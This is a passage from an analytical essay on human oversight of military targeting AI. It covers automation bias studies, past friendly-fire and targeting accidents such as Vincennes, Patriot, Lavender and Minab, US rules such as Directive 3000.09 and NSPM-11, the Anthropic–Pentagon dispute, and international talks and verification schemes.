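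The cadets followed wrong advice less than half as often as the public did. They were also much better at recognising the aircraft, which gave them less reason to believe a machine that got it wrong. But the gap remained after the researchers adjusted for practice scores, age, sex, background in AI and trust in it. Kahn and colleagues suggest that training in AI and in high-stakes decisions may explain the difference, but acknowledge that they cannot prove it. The cadets were volunteers, and the public had taken the test three years earlier, when far fewer people had used a chatbot.

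The last row probably overstates the severity of algorithm aversion. The advice was right in only about half of these rounds, so a figure of 44 per cent means that cadets failed to switch almost nine times out of ten when the advice was correct. But cadets who got 77 per cent right in practice must often have agreed with the correct advice from the start and had nothing to change, and the count seems to include these cases. Kahn and colleagues warn that their measure cannot fully distinguish distrust of the algorithm from confidence in one's first answer. There is some evidence that training reduces automation bias, but we can't tell from these figures whether it affects algorithm aversion.

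The cadets also paid more attention than the matched public to whether the adviser had been tested. They switched in 8.5 per cent of rounds when the instructions said it had been tested extensively, and in 4.6 per cent when it was still in testing. The public hardly distinguished between the two. The cadets' habit is sensible, but in the experiment the description was unrelated to whether the advice was right. A well-trained officer can still make a mistake if the department calls its software well tested when it is not.

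Real targeting software should also be right far more often than the advice in the experiment, and that could make automation bias worse. Kahn and colleagues cite a review of earlier research which found that people made more automation bias errors when the automation was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied. Suppose better software reduces the 100 errors in the earlier example to 50, but the reviewer relaxes because errors are now rare, and catches 50 per cent of them instead of 80. The number of errors missed rises from 20 to 25.

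The cadets decided alone, with no commander waiting and no fear of being shot at. The experiment also couldn't measure errors of omission, in which a person does nothing because the machine has raised no alarm. We have to look at accidents for evidence on real pressure.

### Four cases from real wars

Blaming either "the AI" or "human error" hides much of what went wrong in these cases. Some of the entries below are disputed.

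| Case | Software | People on duty | Institution |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Vincennes*, 1988 | Recorded correct data but displayed them poorly | Took a climbing airliner for a diving fighter | Sent the ship to fight beneath a civilian air route |
| Patriot, 2003 | Classified friendly aircraft as missiles | Accepted the classification | Trained crews to trust the system |
| Lavender, from 2023 | Reportedly marked the wrong person one time in ten | Reportedly spent about 20 seconds on each check | Decided how much error and civilian harm to accept |
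| Minab, 2026 | Reportedly recommended the school site | Missed signs that the site had changed | Kept an outdated record and cut staff who worked on civilian harm |

Kahn and colleagues oversimplify the *Vincennes* case when they treat it as algorithm aversion, in which the ship's Aegis system correctly identified the aircraft as civilian and the crew rejected its answer. Aegis recorded that the aircraft was climbing and sending a civilian identification code, but the crew had to work out from separate readings that it was an airliner. One operator reported a military code, which his equipment had probably picked up from another aircraft at the same airfield. The large displays did not show altitude, so to tell whether the aircraft was climbing, someone had to read a number from a smaller screen, wait and read it again.

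The captain had less than four minutes between first hearing of a possible threat and deciding to fire. Navy investigators concluded that stress and the expectation of an attack had probably led crew members to distort the data without realising it. The ship also lacked radios that could pick up the civilian air-traffic controllers. The crew failed to use correct information from a machine, but a simple arrow beside the altitude might have prevented the mistake.

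In 2003, Patriot missile crews shot down two friendly aircraft after their systems misidentified them as missiles. On 23 March, soon after the invasion of Iraq began, one crew shot down a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait and killed both men aboard. The system had classified the aircraft as a missile homing in on radar, and the signal that should have identified it as friendly was not working. Ten days later, another Patriot unit shot down an American F/A-18 and killed its pilot after the software falsely detected a ballistic missile. Horowitz and Kahn describe a complicated series of human and machine failures, to which an established practice of relying on the automatic settings contributed.

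British investigators found that the crew that hit the Tornado had about a minute to decide and had learned to react quickly and trust the system. If they had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the aircraft as it changed course. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew couldn't easily compare what they saw with anyone else's radar picture.

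Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties during the 2003 invasion of Iraq, while Patriot crews engaged nine Iraqi ballistic missiles. If the Patriot software mistook only one sortie in 10,000 for a missile, it would raise about four false alarms. Nearly a third of its warnings (4 out of 13) would then be false, even though it had classified 99.99 per cent of friendly flights correctly. A crew told only that the system is 99.99 per cent accurate would badly underestimate the chance that a given warning is false.

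### The dispute over Lavender

Unlike the two air-defence crews, who thought they were under attack, the Israeli analysts who worked with Lavender during the war in Gaza faced no such threat. The Israeli magazine *+972* and its Hebrew partner *Local Call* reported in April 2024 that the software scored people in Gaza by how closely their data resembled that of known militants, and marked as many as 37,000 as suspects. The six intelligence officers they interviewed said that analysts often spent only about 20 seconds on a person before approving an attack, mainly to confirm that the target was a man. The officers said this continued even though a sample had shown that the software was wrong about 10 per cent of the time.

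The Israeli military denied that it used AI to identify militants. It described Lavender as a database for cross-checking intelligence, not a list of people forces could attack. It said its procedures require analysts to verify each target independently and assess the expected harm to civilians each time. Kahn and colleagues also think reports of reviews lasting only seconds were probably wrong. They cite later reporting by the *Washington Post* and attribute how Lavender was used to the level of confidence commanders had chosen to accept.

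Written procedures do not show what tired analysts do, and six officers may not have seen the whole process. Records of how long each review took would help settle the matter, but the military has not published any.

If the magazine's figures are right, about 3,700 of the 37,000 people were wrongly on the list. Reviewing each person for 20 seconds would take 206 hours in total. Reviewing each for half an hour would take 18,500 hours, which 100 analysts could complete in under five weeks. So if the military did accept 20-second reviews, volume alone did not force it to. But even half-hour reviews would help little if analysts saw only the data that had produced the score.

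Commanders' choices matter in both accounts. An officer who lowers the score needed to enter the list adds more people to it and usually raises the proportion of mistakes. The software applies the new threshold as instructed, and every later reviewer works from a less accurate list. The officers who spoke to *+972* also said that commanders had accepted 15 or 20 civilian deaths in an attack on a single junior militant. If so, even a correct identification would have led to those deaths.

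### The school in Minab

On the first day of the war with Iran, missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab. A UN mission counted 157 deaths, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). KEYT, an American television station, reported that Iranian state media put the toll at 168 children and 14 adults.

The mistake fairly clearly came from outdated intelligence. The school was less than 100 yards from a naval base of Iran's Revolutionary Guard and had been inside the base's perimeter until a wall went up between 2013 and 2016, according to Amnesty International's analysis of satellite images, reported by Air Force Times. Central Command relied on coordinates based on old data from the Defense Intelligence Agency, according to preliminary findings reported in Ynetnews' *Outdated intel likely led US to carry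 out deadly strike*. An analyst had noticed changes at the site years earlier, but the note never reached the people who needed it, partly because the intelligence systems did not exchange information (The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*).

Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) called the use of outdated intelligence a failure to take all feasible precautions. An official cited by KEYT said the failures went back years and involved several layers of possible mistakes.

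The role of AI is much less clear. In *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, Albergotti (2026) cites former officers and people familiar with the bombing campaign, who thought that the base had probably been on a target list Central Command compiled over decades, and that AI mostly helped with unknown or moving targets. Six months later, IBTimes UK's *Pentagon Blames AI System for Deadly US Strike* (2026) reported that an unreleased Pentagon review named reliance on Palantir's system as a contributing cause, along with outdated intelligence and cuts to the staff who work on civilian harm. EconoTimes, citing Bloomberg, adds that Maven had recommended the school site as a target.

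Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's September article *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery*. The company has an obvious interest in saying so. The former officers who blamed human analysts may also have had an interest in defending the software, and officials who blame Maven may be protecting colleagues.

These accounts can be reconciled. Maven might have recommended the site because its image software wrongly detected something military there. Or it might have ranked the old entry from the target list highly, passing on a human error and perhaps making it look better supported. In the second case, Palantir could argue that Maven had worked correctly, and investigators could still say that officers had relied on it too much.

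Public reporting does not establish which of these happened, what the last reviewer saw on screen or how long that person took. Albergotti's sources did not know whether anyone had used software to compare new satellite images with older ones, which was the usual procedure when a reviewer noticed something odd.

The role of Anthropic's language model, Claude, is also unknown. The New York Times (2026) reported that Claude does not directly create targets but works with Maven and other software to identify points of interest. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in June that he did not know what role, if any, Claude had played in this strike, according to The Next Web. The retired general David Petraeus said in October that he believed a person had made the final decision. He is probably right, but that person could have made the decision without any real chance of catching the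 mistake.

Outsiders may not learn more for a long time. Investigators sent their findings to Central Command in April. The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike* repeats a CNN report that the Pentagon then delayed a related review of the intelligence. By late November, the Pentagon had still not released its conclusions.

The record had been out of date for years, so haste does not explain the original error. According to Albergotti's sources, staff would normally check a prepared target again in the 24 to 48 hours before a strike. A reviewer could have spent an hour comparing the coordinates with the same old record and found nothing wrong.

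A search of public sources would probably have identified the school, because it had its own website. Searching for ten minutes on each of the first day's 1,000 targets would take about 167 hours, which 21 people could cover in one eight-hour shift. Speed may still have mattered if it discouraged anyone from organising such a search, and the reported staff cuts would have made one harder. Former officials told O'Connor that the AI-supported systems in this war had largely done what their programmers intended, but that the people behind them might be unable to keep up.

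### Could machines make fewer mistakes?

The Minab strike also supports an argument for more automation. Albergotti's sources thought that AI would have been unlikely to make this mistake, because software can compare thousands of old and new images and search public websites without getting tired. Central Command seems to agree. The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* reports that the command has since tightened its targeting procedures and expanded its use of AI to verify intelligence. This could help a great deal if the checking software uses different sources from the software that proposes targets. If both use the same outdated database, the checking software will tend to confirm the proposed targets.

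People make serious mistakes without software too. In *We Shot the Wrong People*, Ramos (2026) describes leading a US Army Ranger platoon in Afghanistan in 2009. Twenty hours into a firefight, radio intercepts indicated that the enemy was closing in, his snipers reported movement, and his machine-gun team confirmed it. He authorised them to fire, and two American soldiers were wounded. The three sources had agreed, but the snipers and gunners were exhausted, expecting an attack, and watching the same ridge.

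Ramos thinks that AI that combined sensor data and pointed out contradictions might have changed the outcome. He still wants a person to make the decision in close combat. He argues that software can estimate whether a shape is a rifle but does not understand why a child is crouching beside a road. He thinks autonomous weapons may work in less cluttered places, such as the open ocean. His own mistake shows that human understanding also fails under fire, though it doesn't show that a machine would have understood better.

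The roboticist Ronald Arkin has argued for years that machines could behave better than soldiers in some situations. A robot has no life to protect, so it can hold its fire until it is more certain, and it feels neither fear nor a wish for revenge. The crew of the *Vincennes* could not risk their own ship by waiting. But commanders would have to accept losing some robots in exchange for fewer mistakes, and the fear of defeat that makes them want faster weapons may also make them unwilling to let a robot wait.

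Albergotti compares military AI with self-driving cars, which have some terrible accidents but may be safer overall. In November 2026, Fortune reported Waymo's finding that, over more than 270 million driverless miles, its cars were involved in 82 per cent fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers. This is a strong reason not to assume that human control is safer. But Waymo's cars drive on roads the company has mapped, among drivers who mostly want to avoid a collision, and police and insurers record the accidents. In war, the enemy tries to cause mistakes, and many deaths are never properly investigated.

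Automation can also lower the error rate while increasing deaths, because it lets a force attack more often. Suppose people alone approve 100 strikes a day and 5 per cent are wrong, while people with software approve 1,000 and 1 per cent are wrong. The error rate falls by four-fifths, but mistaken strikes rise from 5 to 10 a day. Whether this is better depends on what the extra 900 strikes achieve. They might save lives overall if they shorten the war, but if they mainly use up a list of targets, the force gains little for the extra mistakes.

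### A comparison that would test the claim

No published study seems to compare people and machines on whole decisions to attack. The early tests of Maven against human analysts are out of date and measured only whether each could recognise what was in a picture.

A fair test would use thousands of past or staged cases in which the organisers know the truth, including cases with civilians, decoys and out-of-date records. The organisers would assign the cases at random to people working alone, software working alone, and people working with software, all at the pace of a real campaign. An opposing team would try to fool all three groups. Judges who did not know which group had made each decision would then count wrongful attacks and missed targets separately.

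The test should count both wrongful attacks and real targets hit, because a system could avoid hitting civilians by never approving an attack. The fairest way to compare the groups is to count each group's wrongful attacks at settings where they all hit the same share of real targets. The organisers should also vary the time available. If people with software do well with ten minutes per case but no better than software alone with 30 seconds, the human check adds little at the faster pace.

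Such a test would have to be large. If p₁ and p₂ are the two error rates, the number of cases that each group needs for an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference, at the usual 5 per cent significance level, is roughly

n ≈ 7.84 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)².

A test needs about 2,300 cases in each group to distinguish an error rate of 2 per cent from one of 1 per cent, and about 47,000 in each to distinguish one error in 1,000 from one in 2,000. A two-week exercise with 20 problems therefore cannot show that software makes rare, disastrous mistakes less often than people do.

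An army could also run the software during real operations and record its recommendations without showing them to the people who decide. That would avoid the artificial conditions of an exercise, but investigators mostly learn the truth about targets that someone has attacked. If a reviewer refuses a strike and the building was a school, nobody may ever confirm that the refusal was right. To count errors accurately, the army would have to investigate a random sample of the targets it had spared as well as those it had hit.

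## Rules and designs meant to keep human judgment

Armed forces already have rules on what machines may decide. The main American one is Directive 3000.09, on autonomy in weapons, which the Pentagon issued in 2012 and rewrote in 2023.

### What Directive 3000.09 requires

The Department of Defense requires autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it has never formally defined "appropriate". According to Just Security, American diplomats told the United Nations in 2016 that the vagueness was deliberate because the right level depends on the circumstances. A ship's crew with half a minute to respond to missiles can therefore meet the same standard as a staff that may have months to plan the bombing of a building.

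Nobody has to approve each attack, but the weapon has to work against an enemy who adapts to it, and trained operators have to be able to understand its controls. It must also finish its attack within the time and area the commander intended, or else stop or request instructions from an operator. These requirements would rule out many careless designs. They do not specify how long an officer should study a target, or what other evidence to look for, before approving an attack.

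Most autonomous weapons that are not purely defensive also need a senior review. Three top officials must approve the weapon before formal development begins, and three must approve it again before it enters service. A weapon already in service needs a new review if engineers add an autonomous mode, or if changes to its algorithms, targets or surroundings take it outside what the officials approved. A broadly worded approval could cover many later changes, which matters more now that the Pentagon wants new AI models in use within 30 days of release.

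Several kinds of weapon are exempt from the review:

- semi-autonomous weapons with no autonomous mode
- operator-supervised weapons that defend bases or crewed vehicles against sudden or overwhelming attacks, if they aim at objects and not people
- operator-supervised weapons that defend uncrewed vehicles, with the same restriction
- autonomous weapons that use non-lethal means such as jamming against equipment

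The exemption for bases and crewed vehicles is close to Robert Work's exception for machine speed, but the one for uncrewed vehicles goes further. Zachary Kallenborn of George Mason University told Breaking Defense that the word "defending" was "doing a ton of work". He gave the example of a robot dog that carries supplies and has an automatic cannon to protect itself. If it wandered near enemy tanks, it could open fire without having gone through senior review, because a tank counts as equipment even with a crew inside.

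Paul Scharre also pointed out that since 2023, the person who supervises a base's defences has not had to be at the base. If the network fails, the weapon may still fire while nobody can see what it is doing. This could save the base if an enemy jams the link before attacking, but it could also lead to accidents like the Patriot ones in 2003.

The semi-autonomous class even includes missiles that find their target after launch, as long as the crew's tactics make it likely that only the chosen target will be in the area the missile searches. The directive does not specify how likely this must be. The deputy secretary of defense can also waive the senior review in cases of urgent military need.

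In 2019 a spokesperson told Breaking Defense that no weapon had yet had to go through the review. The Pentagon later declined to tell campaigners whether that was still true. Project Whiplash, an effort to build autonomous armed jet skis, might be a candidate for the review.

*Decoding the Defense Department's Updated Directive on Autonomous Weapons* (Kahn, 2023) explains that the directive does not ban any weapon. Human Rights Watch had called the 2012 version the world's first moratorium on fully autonomous weapons, and some Pentagon officials also treated it as a barrier. Michael Klare of the Arms Control Association thought the longer 2023 text would make approval easier, since managers would at least know what they had to do.

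### The order to revise it

President Trump signed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) on 5 June. It gave the Pentagon 90 days, until 3 September, to update the directive and ordered a review every year after that. No revised text seems to have become public by early December, so outsiders still have only the 2023 version. The Pentagon may be late, or it may have made changes that it has not released. The memorandum separately called for a classified annex.

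The memorandum gives some idea of what a revision would contain. It calls for AI that is reliable, robust, steerable and controllable, and defines controllability as being able to monitor what a system does and correct it as needed. This is a weaker requirement than a check before each attack, because an officer could claim to meet it by fixing a targeting program after it had sent a missile to the wrong building. According to the law firm Crowell & Moring, the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies also had 120 days to write standard methods for testing AI, which go to the White House for review before publication "where appropriate".

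Small Wars Journal (2026) summarises the memorandum as keeping commanders at every level personally accountable. However, the duties in that passage concern free speech, ideological bias and surveillance, not mistaken strikes. Commanders remain answerable for such strikes under the law of war, but the memorandum adds nothing about how to establish who was responsible when software proposed the target.

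### Whether to count targeting software as a weapon

The directive covers only weapons, so it largely does not apply to Maven, even though Maven can affect who dies more than any single missile's guidance system does. An article from the Institute for National Strategic Studies, a Pentagon research centre, calls the directive necessary but too limited in scope and depth for current military AI.

CSIS proposes to close the gap by redefining an autonomous weapon as any agent that can select and engage targets by itself once someone has activated it, whether the agent is inside a munition or is the software that commands one. CSIS reasons that the present test already concerns what a system does, not what it is made of, so a program that picks targets and sends drones to attack them meets the test just as a drone that does both would.

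This would matter most for future software that runs a whole attack. It would change less for Maven as officers use it today, because a person still approves each strike. If the Pentagon counted Maven as a weapon, it would probably classify it as semi-autonomous, a class that already includes systems that point out possible targets to an operator. Maven would then need realistic testing, a legal review and an interface that trained users can understand. These requirements would help, but Maven still wouldn't need the senior review.

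The proposal comes from two analysts who also want the United States to adopt autonomy faster and who warn that "indefinite caution is not a neutral posture". They may see a clear rule as a way to speed adoption, as Klare did in 2023. The rule would burden developers of software that changes often. Under the directive, engineers have to test each change to make sure it has not weakened critical safety features, so a company that updates its model every month would have to repeat those tests every month or delay the update.

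### The Senate's defence bill

Congress could put stricter rules into law. The Senate Armed Services Committee approved a set of them on 10 June as part of its defence authorisation bill for 2027, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). The bill keeps the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" but lists what a system must provide:

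- supervision by a human operator
- a way to intervene or end an attack
- a fail-safe that allows manual control
- enough data for the operator to monitor it
- records of the data and logic behind each choice of target

The Pentagon would also have to keep a central collection of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. The bill bans using AI for any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon, but not for choosing nuclear targets. Senator Kirsten Gillibrand had proposed banning that use in a separate bill.

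Senator Mark Kelly contributed a defense bill provision meant to keep human authority over lethal force (O'Shaughnessy and Oyer, 2026, *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure 'ultimate human responsibility'*). The committee handling the bill also urged the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the technology, so the provision is an attempt to regulate autonomous weapons, not stop them.

The list is more specific than the directive, but it doesn't settle what a drone should do when its link is jammed and it cannot send data to its operator or accept manual control. The drone would have to abort if the bill requires these functions at every moment, but could carry on alone if the bill requires them only while the link works. Enforcement is another weak point. The Pentagon's independent testing office would have to check that the systems work against a capable enemy, and the Pentagon has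 asked to cut that office's budget by two-thirds.

The bill's rules on human judgment had apparently not become law by mid-November because of disputes that have little to do with them. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Defense, 2027*, a summary of a related spending bill, still refers to the authorisation act by its Senate bill number. Lee (2026) reports in *House Passes $1.15 Trillion Defense Spending Bill* that Democrats blocked the Senate version in July because of the war in Iran, and that the House passed its own a week later by 216 votes to 212. House leaders planned to attach it to a bill on voter identification that had stalled in the Senate.

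### Anthropic and the Pentagon

A company can also try to use a contract to limit what its software does. Early in 2026 Anthropic sought assurances that the government would not use its model, Claude, in fully autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused any restrictions, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (October 2026).

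Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that current models were not reliable enough to choose and attack targets without a person, though he did not rule out such weapons permanently. Pentagon officials replied that they had no plans to use AI that way, but that a supplier should not be able to forbid a lawful use. The Pentagon then designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label that can exclude a company's products from defence work.

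Courts have reached different results under different laws. In August a federal court in California found one designation to be unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. On 25 September a federal appeals court upheld a parallel designation 2–1. The majority agreed with the government that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (November 2026). On 13 October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, and the ruling still stood in mid-November. Neither ruling settles what software may decide in war, because both concern how the government treated a supplier.

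The government has a strong argument for control over software already in use, because no commander could rely on a targeting program that its maker might switch off during a battle. NSPM-11 made this a general policy, requiring agencies to ensure, through contracts or other means, that no company can disable or materially change an AI system the military depends on without the government's knowledge and approval. Agencies must also end contracts with companies that repeatedly violate the policy, with exceptions of up to a year.

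A restriction in a contract differs from a hidden switch because the government can read the restriction and refuse to sign. The argument that elected governments should set the limits would be more convincing if the government's own public limit were more specific than "appropriate".

Anthropic's condition that Claude be kept out of fully autonomous weapons would also have covered less than many people assumed. Officers used Claude alongside Maven in the war with Iran, where a person formally approved the strikes. The Pentagon could have accepted the condition and kept using Claude to help choose targets.

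### Control during an attack or command beforehand

Article 36, a British campaign group, introduced the term "meaningful human control" into the debate in 2013. It usually means that people must have enough information, time and power to decide on the use of force, but governments have never agreed on a definition. Many supporters take it to mean that a person should judge each attack.

Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven (2018) propose a looser philosophical version. It requires that the system respond to the reasons that matter to people in the situation, and that at least one person understand the system and be answerable for what it does. A system could meet both conditions without a person approving every target.

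Under "meaningful human command," a commander would set goals and limits while there is time to think, and the machine would act within them later. The ethicist Kate Devitt (2023) compares this to an advance care directive, in which patients state what doctors should do if they can no longer speak for themselves. The comparison also shows the idea's weakness, because a commander cannot foresee everything that might enter a target area, just as patients write these directives without knowing exactly which illness they will have.

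Three cases show where each standard works. In the table, "control" has its stricter meaning, that a person judges each attack.

| Case | Control | Command |
|---|---|---|
| Sixty missiles approach a ship | Fails, since the crew has half a second for each | Works if the limits exclude friendly and civilian aircraft |
| A drone loses contact | The drone may finish an attack on a marked target but may not choose another | The drone may search within a set area, time and target type |
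| A planned strike on a building | Works if the reviewer has current, independent information | An old approval may satisfy it, even if the building has changed |

Command is the better standard for the missiles, and its safety depends on how narrowly the crew sets the limits. After a Patriot shot down a British Tornado in 2003, investigators found that the system's criteria for recognising a radar-homing missile were too broad because they covered missiles from around the world, not just those Iraq might have had.

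A ship's defence system could be set to fire automatically only at objects faster than 500 metres a second. Airliners fly at about 250 metres a second, so the system should leave them alone. It would also leave slower missiles to the crew. A missile that appears 30 kilometres away and flies at 250 metres a second takes two minutes to arrive, which gives the crew some time to decide. But if sixty such missiles arrived together, the crew would have only two seconds for each.

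For the drone, the answer depends on how old the commander's information is. If there is a 5 per cent chance each hour that civilians will enter an empty valley, the chance that any have entered is about 10 per cent after two hours and 71 per cent after a day. An order that was reasonable one morning may be reckless by the next, so authority given in advance needs an expiry time.

Command, in the sense of setting the goal and the limits beforehand, works worst as a safeguard when the target is a building. An officer who approved the Minab site from an old target list could claim to have done this, even though the school had by then been separate from the base for about ten years. Someone could have checked the site again shortly before the strike, because a building does not move.

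These cases suggest combining the two standards. A person would judge each attack whenever time and communications allow, and advance authority would apply only when they do not. Eisenhower's instructions to his nuclear commanders worked similarly, since the authority lapsed as soon as someone could reach the president. A drone that regained its link would likewise have to report what it had found and wait for an answer. A headquarters that hired too few reviewers could say it had no time to check, so the rule would also have to set a minimum number of reviewers.

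### Designs that give people time or set limits

No single safeguard deals with every pressure to delegate, and each of them costs something.

| Safeguard | Pressure it relieves | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Limits on area, time and target type | Lost links and too few operators | Targets outside the limits escape |
| Minimum review time | Superiors' demands for a faster pace | Some moving targets escape |
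| More reviewers | Too many decisions for the staff | Pay, training and wider access to secrets |
| Abort function | Too little time to check before launch | Needs a link, and an enemy may try to trigger it |
| Records | Suspicion about what a force or its rival has delegated | Work, secrecy and fear of blame |

A limit on area works only if the weapon can measure its position accurately. A drone without satellite navigation drifts from its estimated position. If the error is 2 per cent of the distance flown, it reaches one kilometre after 50 kilometres. A drone ordered to stay in a square four kilometres wide could then attack vehicles in a village outside it. To prevent this, designers would have to leave a one-kilometre margin on every side, which would shrink the usable square to two kilometres wide, a quarter of the original area.

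The commander can also limit the number of attacks. If a hundred drones share a fault that makes buses look like missile launchers, all of them may attack buses before anyone notices. The commander could require the group to stop after ten attacks until a person has reviewed the results, which would limit the error to ten attacks. However, jamming might prevent the group from ever receiving permission to continue.

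Minimum review times suit targets that are neither moving nor about to fire. The Kabul strike showed that time alone is not enough, so the rule should also require checking the target against a source that did not produce the original recommendation. The rule would need an exception for emergencies, which staff under pressure may stretch. If a headquarters labels nine targets in ten as urgent, the minimum time offers little protection, and the commander should find out why so many are labeled that way.

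An army that can afford to strike 1,000 targets a day can also afford enough people to review them. Spending half an hour on each target would take 63 reviewers, who would cost about $9.5 million a year at the $150,000 each assumed earlier for drone operators. That is roughly the price of five Tomahawk cruise missiles at $2 million apiece. Covering leave and days off would take more people, and finding enough with the right training may be harder than paying them.

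An abort function lets staff keep checking a target after launch. A cruise missile that flies 600 kilometres at 250 metres a second is in the air for 40 minutes. During that time, staff with a working link to the missile could look at new images and call it off. This relieves the pressure for an instant decision without delaying the strike. However, officers may approve doubtful launches because they expect someone to correct any mistake later.

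As with drones, designers must choose whether a jammed missile continues or aborts by default. An enemy who steals the abort code can defeat either design. The same worry is behind NSPM-11's ban on vendors' switches, though an abort function controlled by the commander serves the opposite purpose.

Records can show whether the other safeguards work, though they do not give anyone more time to decide. A useful record would include the length of each review, what was on the screen, the software version, and the targets that reviewers refused. Outsiders still do not know the first two for Lavender or Minab. One-way drones need to send their data before impact, which destroys their memory. Reports of near misses depend on people's willingness to admit them. American pilots have been able to report theirs in confidence to NASA since 1976, and soldiers would probably need similar protection.

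### Talks in Geneva and between Washington and Beijing

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons at the United Nations since 2013. The UN had hoped for a binding ban on fully autonomous weapons by 2026, but Just Security reports that disagreement over how to define them was one reason the talks made little progress. On 21 November 2026, governments in Geneva agreed to start developing international rules. Experts have two years to draft a text. The governments did not decide whether it would be legally binding, according to The Science Diplomat's *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (November 2026). The United States had proposed a five-year path to a non-binding agreement, and Russia has also resisted binding rules.

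The wording has already caused trouble. Drafts from 2025 referred to "context-appropriate human judgement and control", which combined the American term with the campaigners'. In September 2026, *США та росія послабили правила для бойового ШІ* (2026), a report by the Ukrainian news agency УНН, described a draft that no longer required a person to check the target before a strike, and blamed the United States and Russia for the change. The Geneva talks work by consensus, so a single government can block a text. A weaker rule may be necessary to include the countries with the most weapons, but a rule that lets each of them decide what is appropriate would change little.

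In 2021 the International Committee of the Red Cross proposed banning autonomous weapons that target people or whose effects nobody can predict well enough, and limiting the rest by type of target, area, duration and scale. A careful commander would set similar limits anyway, so armed forces might accept them more easily than a general duty of control. The ban on targeting people would be hard to apply to tanks and lorries, which have people inside.

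The United States and China have made the most progress on human control of nuclear weapons. In November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that people should keep control of the decision to use them. After a summit in September 2026, the United States announced a dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting incidents, according to Axios's *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (September 2026).

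When Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen in November, Trump said they had agreed that some "joint guardrails" were needed. The Chinese account was that AI should remain "always under human control", according to Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (December 2026). The US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, went further, saying the leaders had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI...* (November 2026) reported that no written statement after the talks included this.

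Each country could keep these promises and still delegate many decisions to AI. A person who switches on a drone and sends it into a valley counts as "involved". In a 2018 paper for the Geneva talks, China proposed banning weapons that meet several criteria, one of which is that nobody can stop them once they have started. The ban would not cover a weapon with an off switch, even if nobody ever used the switch. The incident channel may be more useful in the short term because it would let one side explain an accident before the other responded.

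### How could anyone check?

Inspectors have been able to count nuclear missiles and bombers because these are large, few and hard to hide. A limit on software is harder to check because there is much less to see. A UN panel reported in 2021 that Libyan government forces might have used Turkish Kargu-2 drones to attack convoys and retreating fighters without a data link to an operator. The manufacturer disputes that the drones acted autonomously. If investigators cannot settle that question after a known attack, they will struggle to establish what thousands of stored drones would do.

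Reading the code would not be enough either. Inspectors could compute a digital fingerprint, known as a hash, of a drone's software and check that it matches a version they have examined. That would prove which program the drone carried that day, but the army could load another the next morning. If the approved program uses a neural network, it may also behave in ways the inspectors did not foresee. Governments would also be reluctant to show an enemy how their weapons recognise targets.

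In 2013, the physicists Mark Gubrud and Jürgen Altmann proposed a way to detect changes to records of attacks. For every attack, the force would save a sealed record of what the operator saw and ordered, and send only the record's hash, a short code computed from its contents, to an international body. The body would learn nothing about the attack from the hash. If someone later questioned the attack, the government would open the record and inspectors would compute its hash again. Any alteration would produce a different hash, so the government could not change the record undetected. A common type of hash takes up 32 bytes, so 1,000 attacks would require only 32 kilobytes of hashes.

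The scheme would help most in a situation like the trust game, where each side wants to hold back if it can be confident that the other is doing the same. But a record might prove that a person pressed a button without showing that they had any chance to notice a mistake, so it would have to include the time taken and the information available. A government could also leave some attacks out, though the victims of a strike usually know that it happened and could ask for the record.
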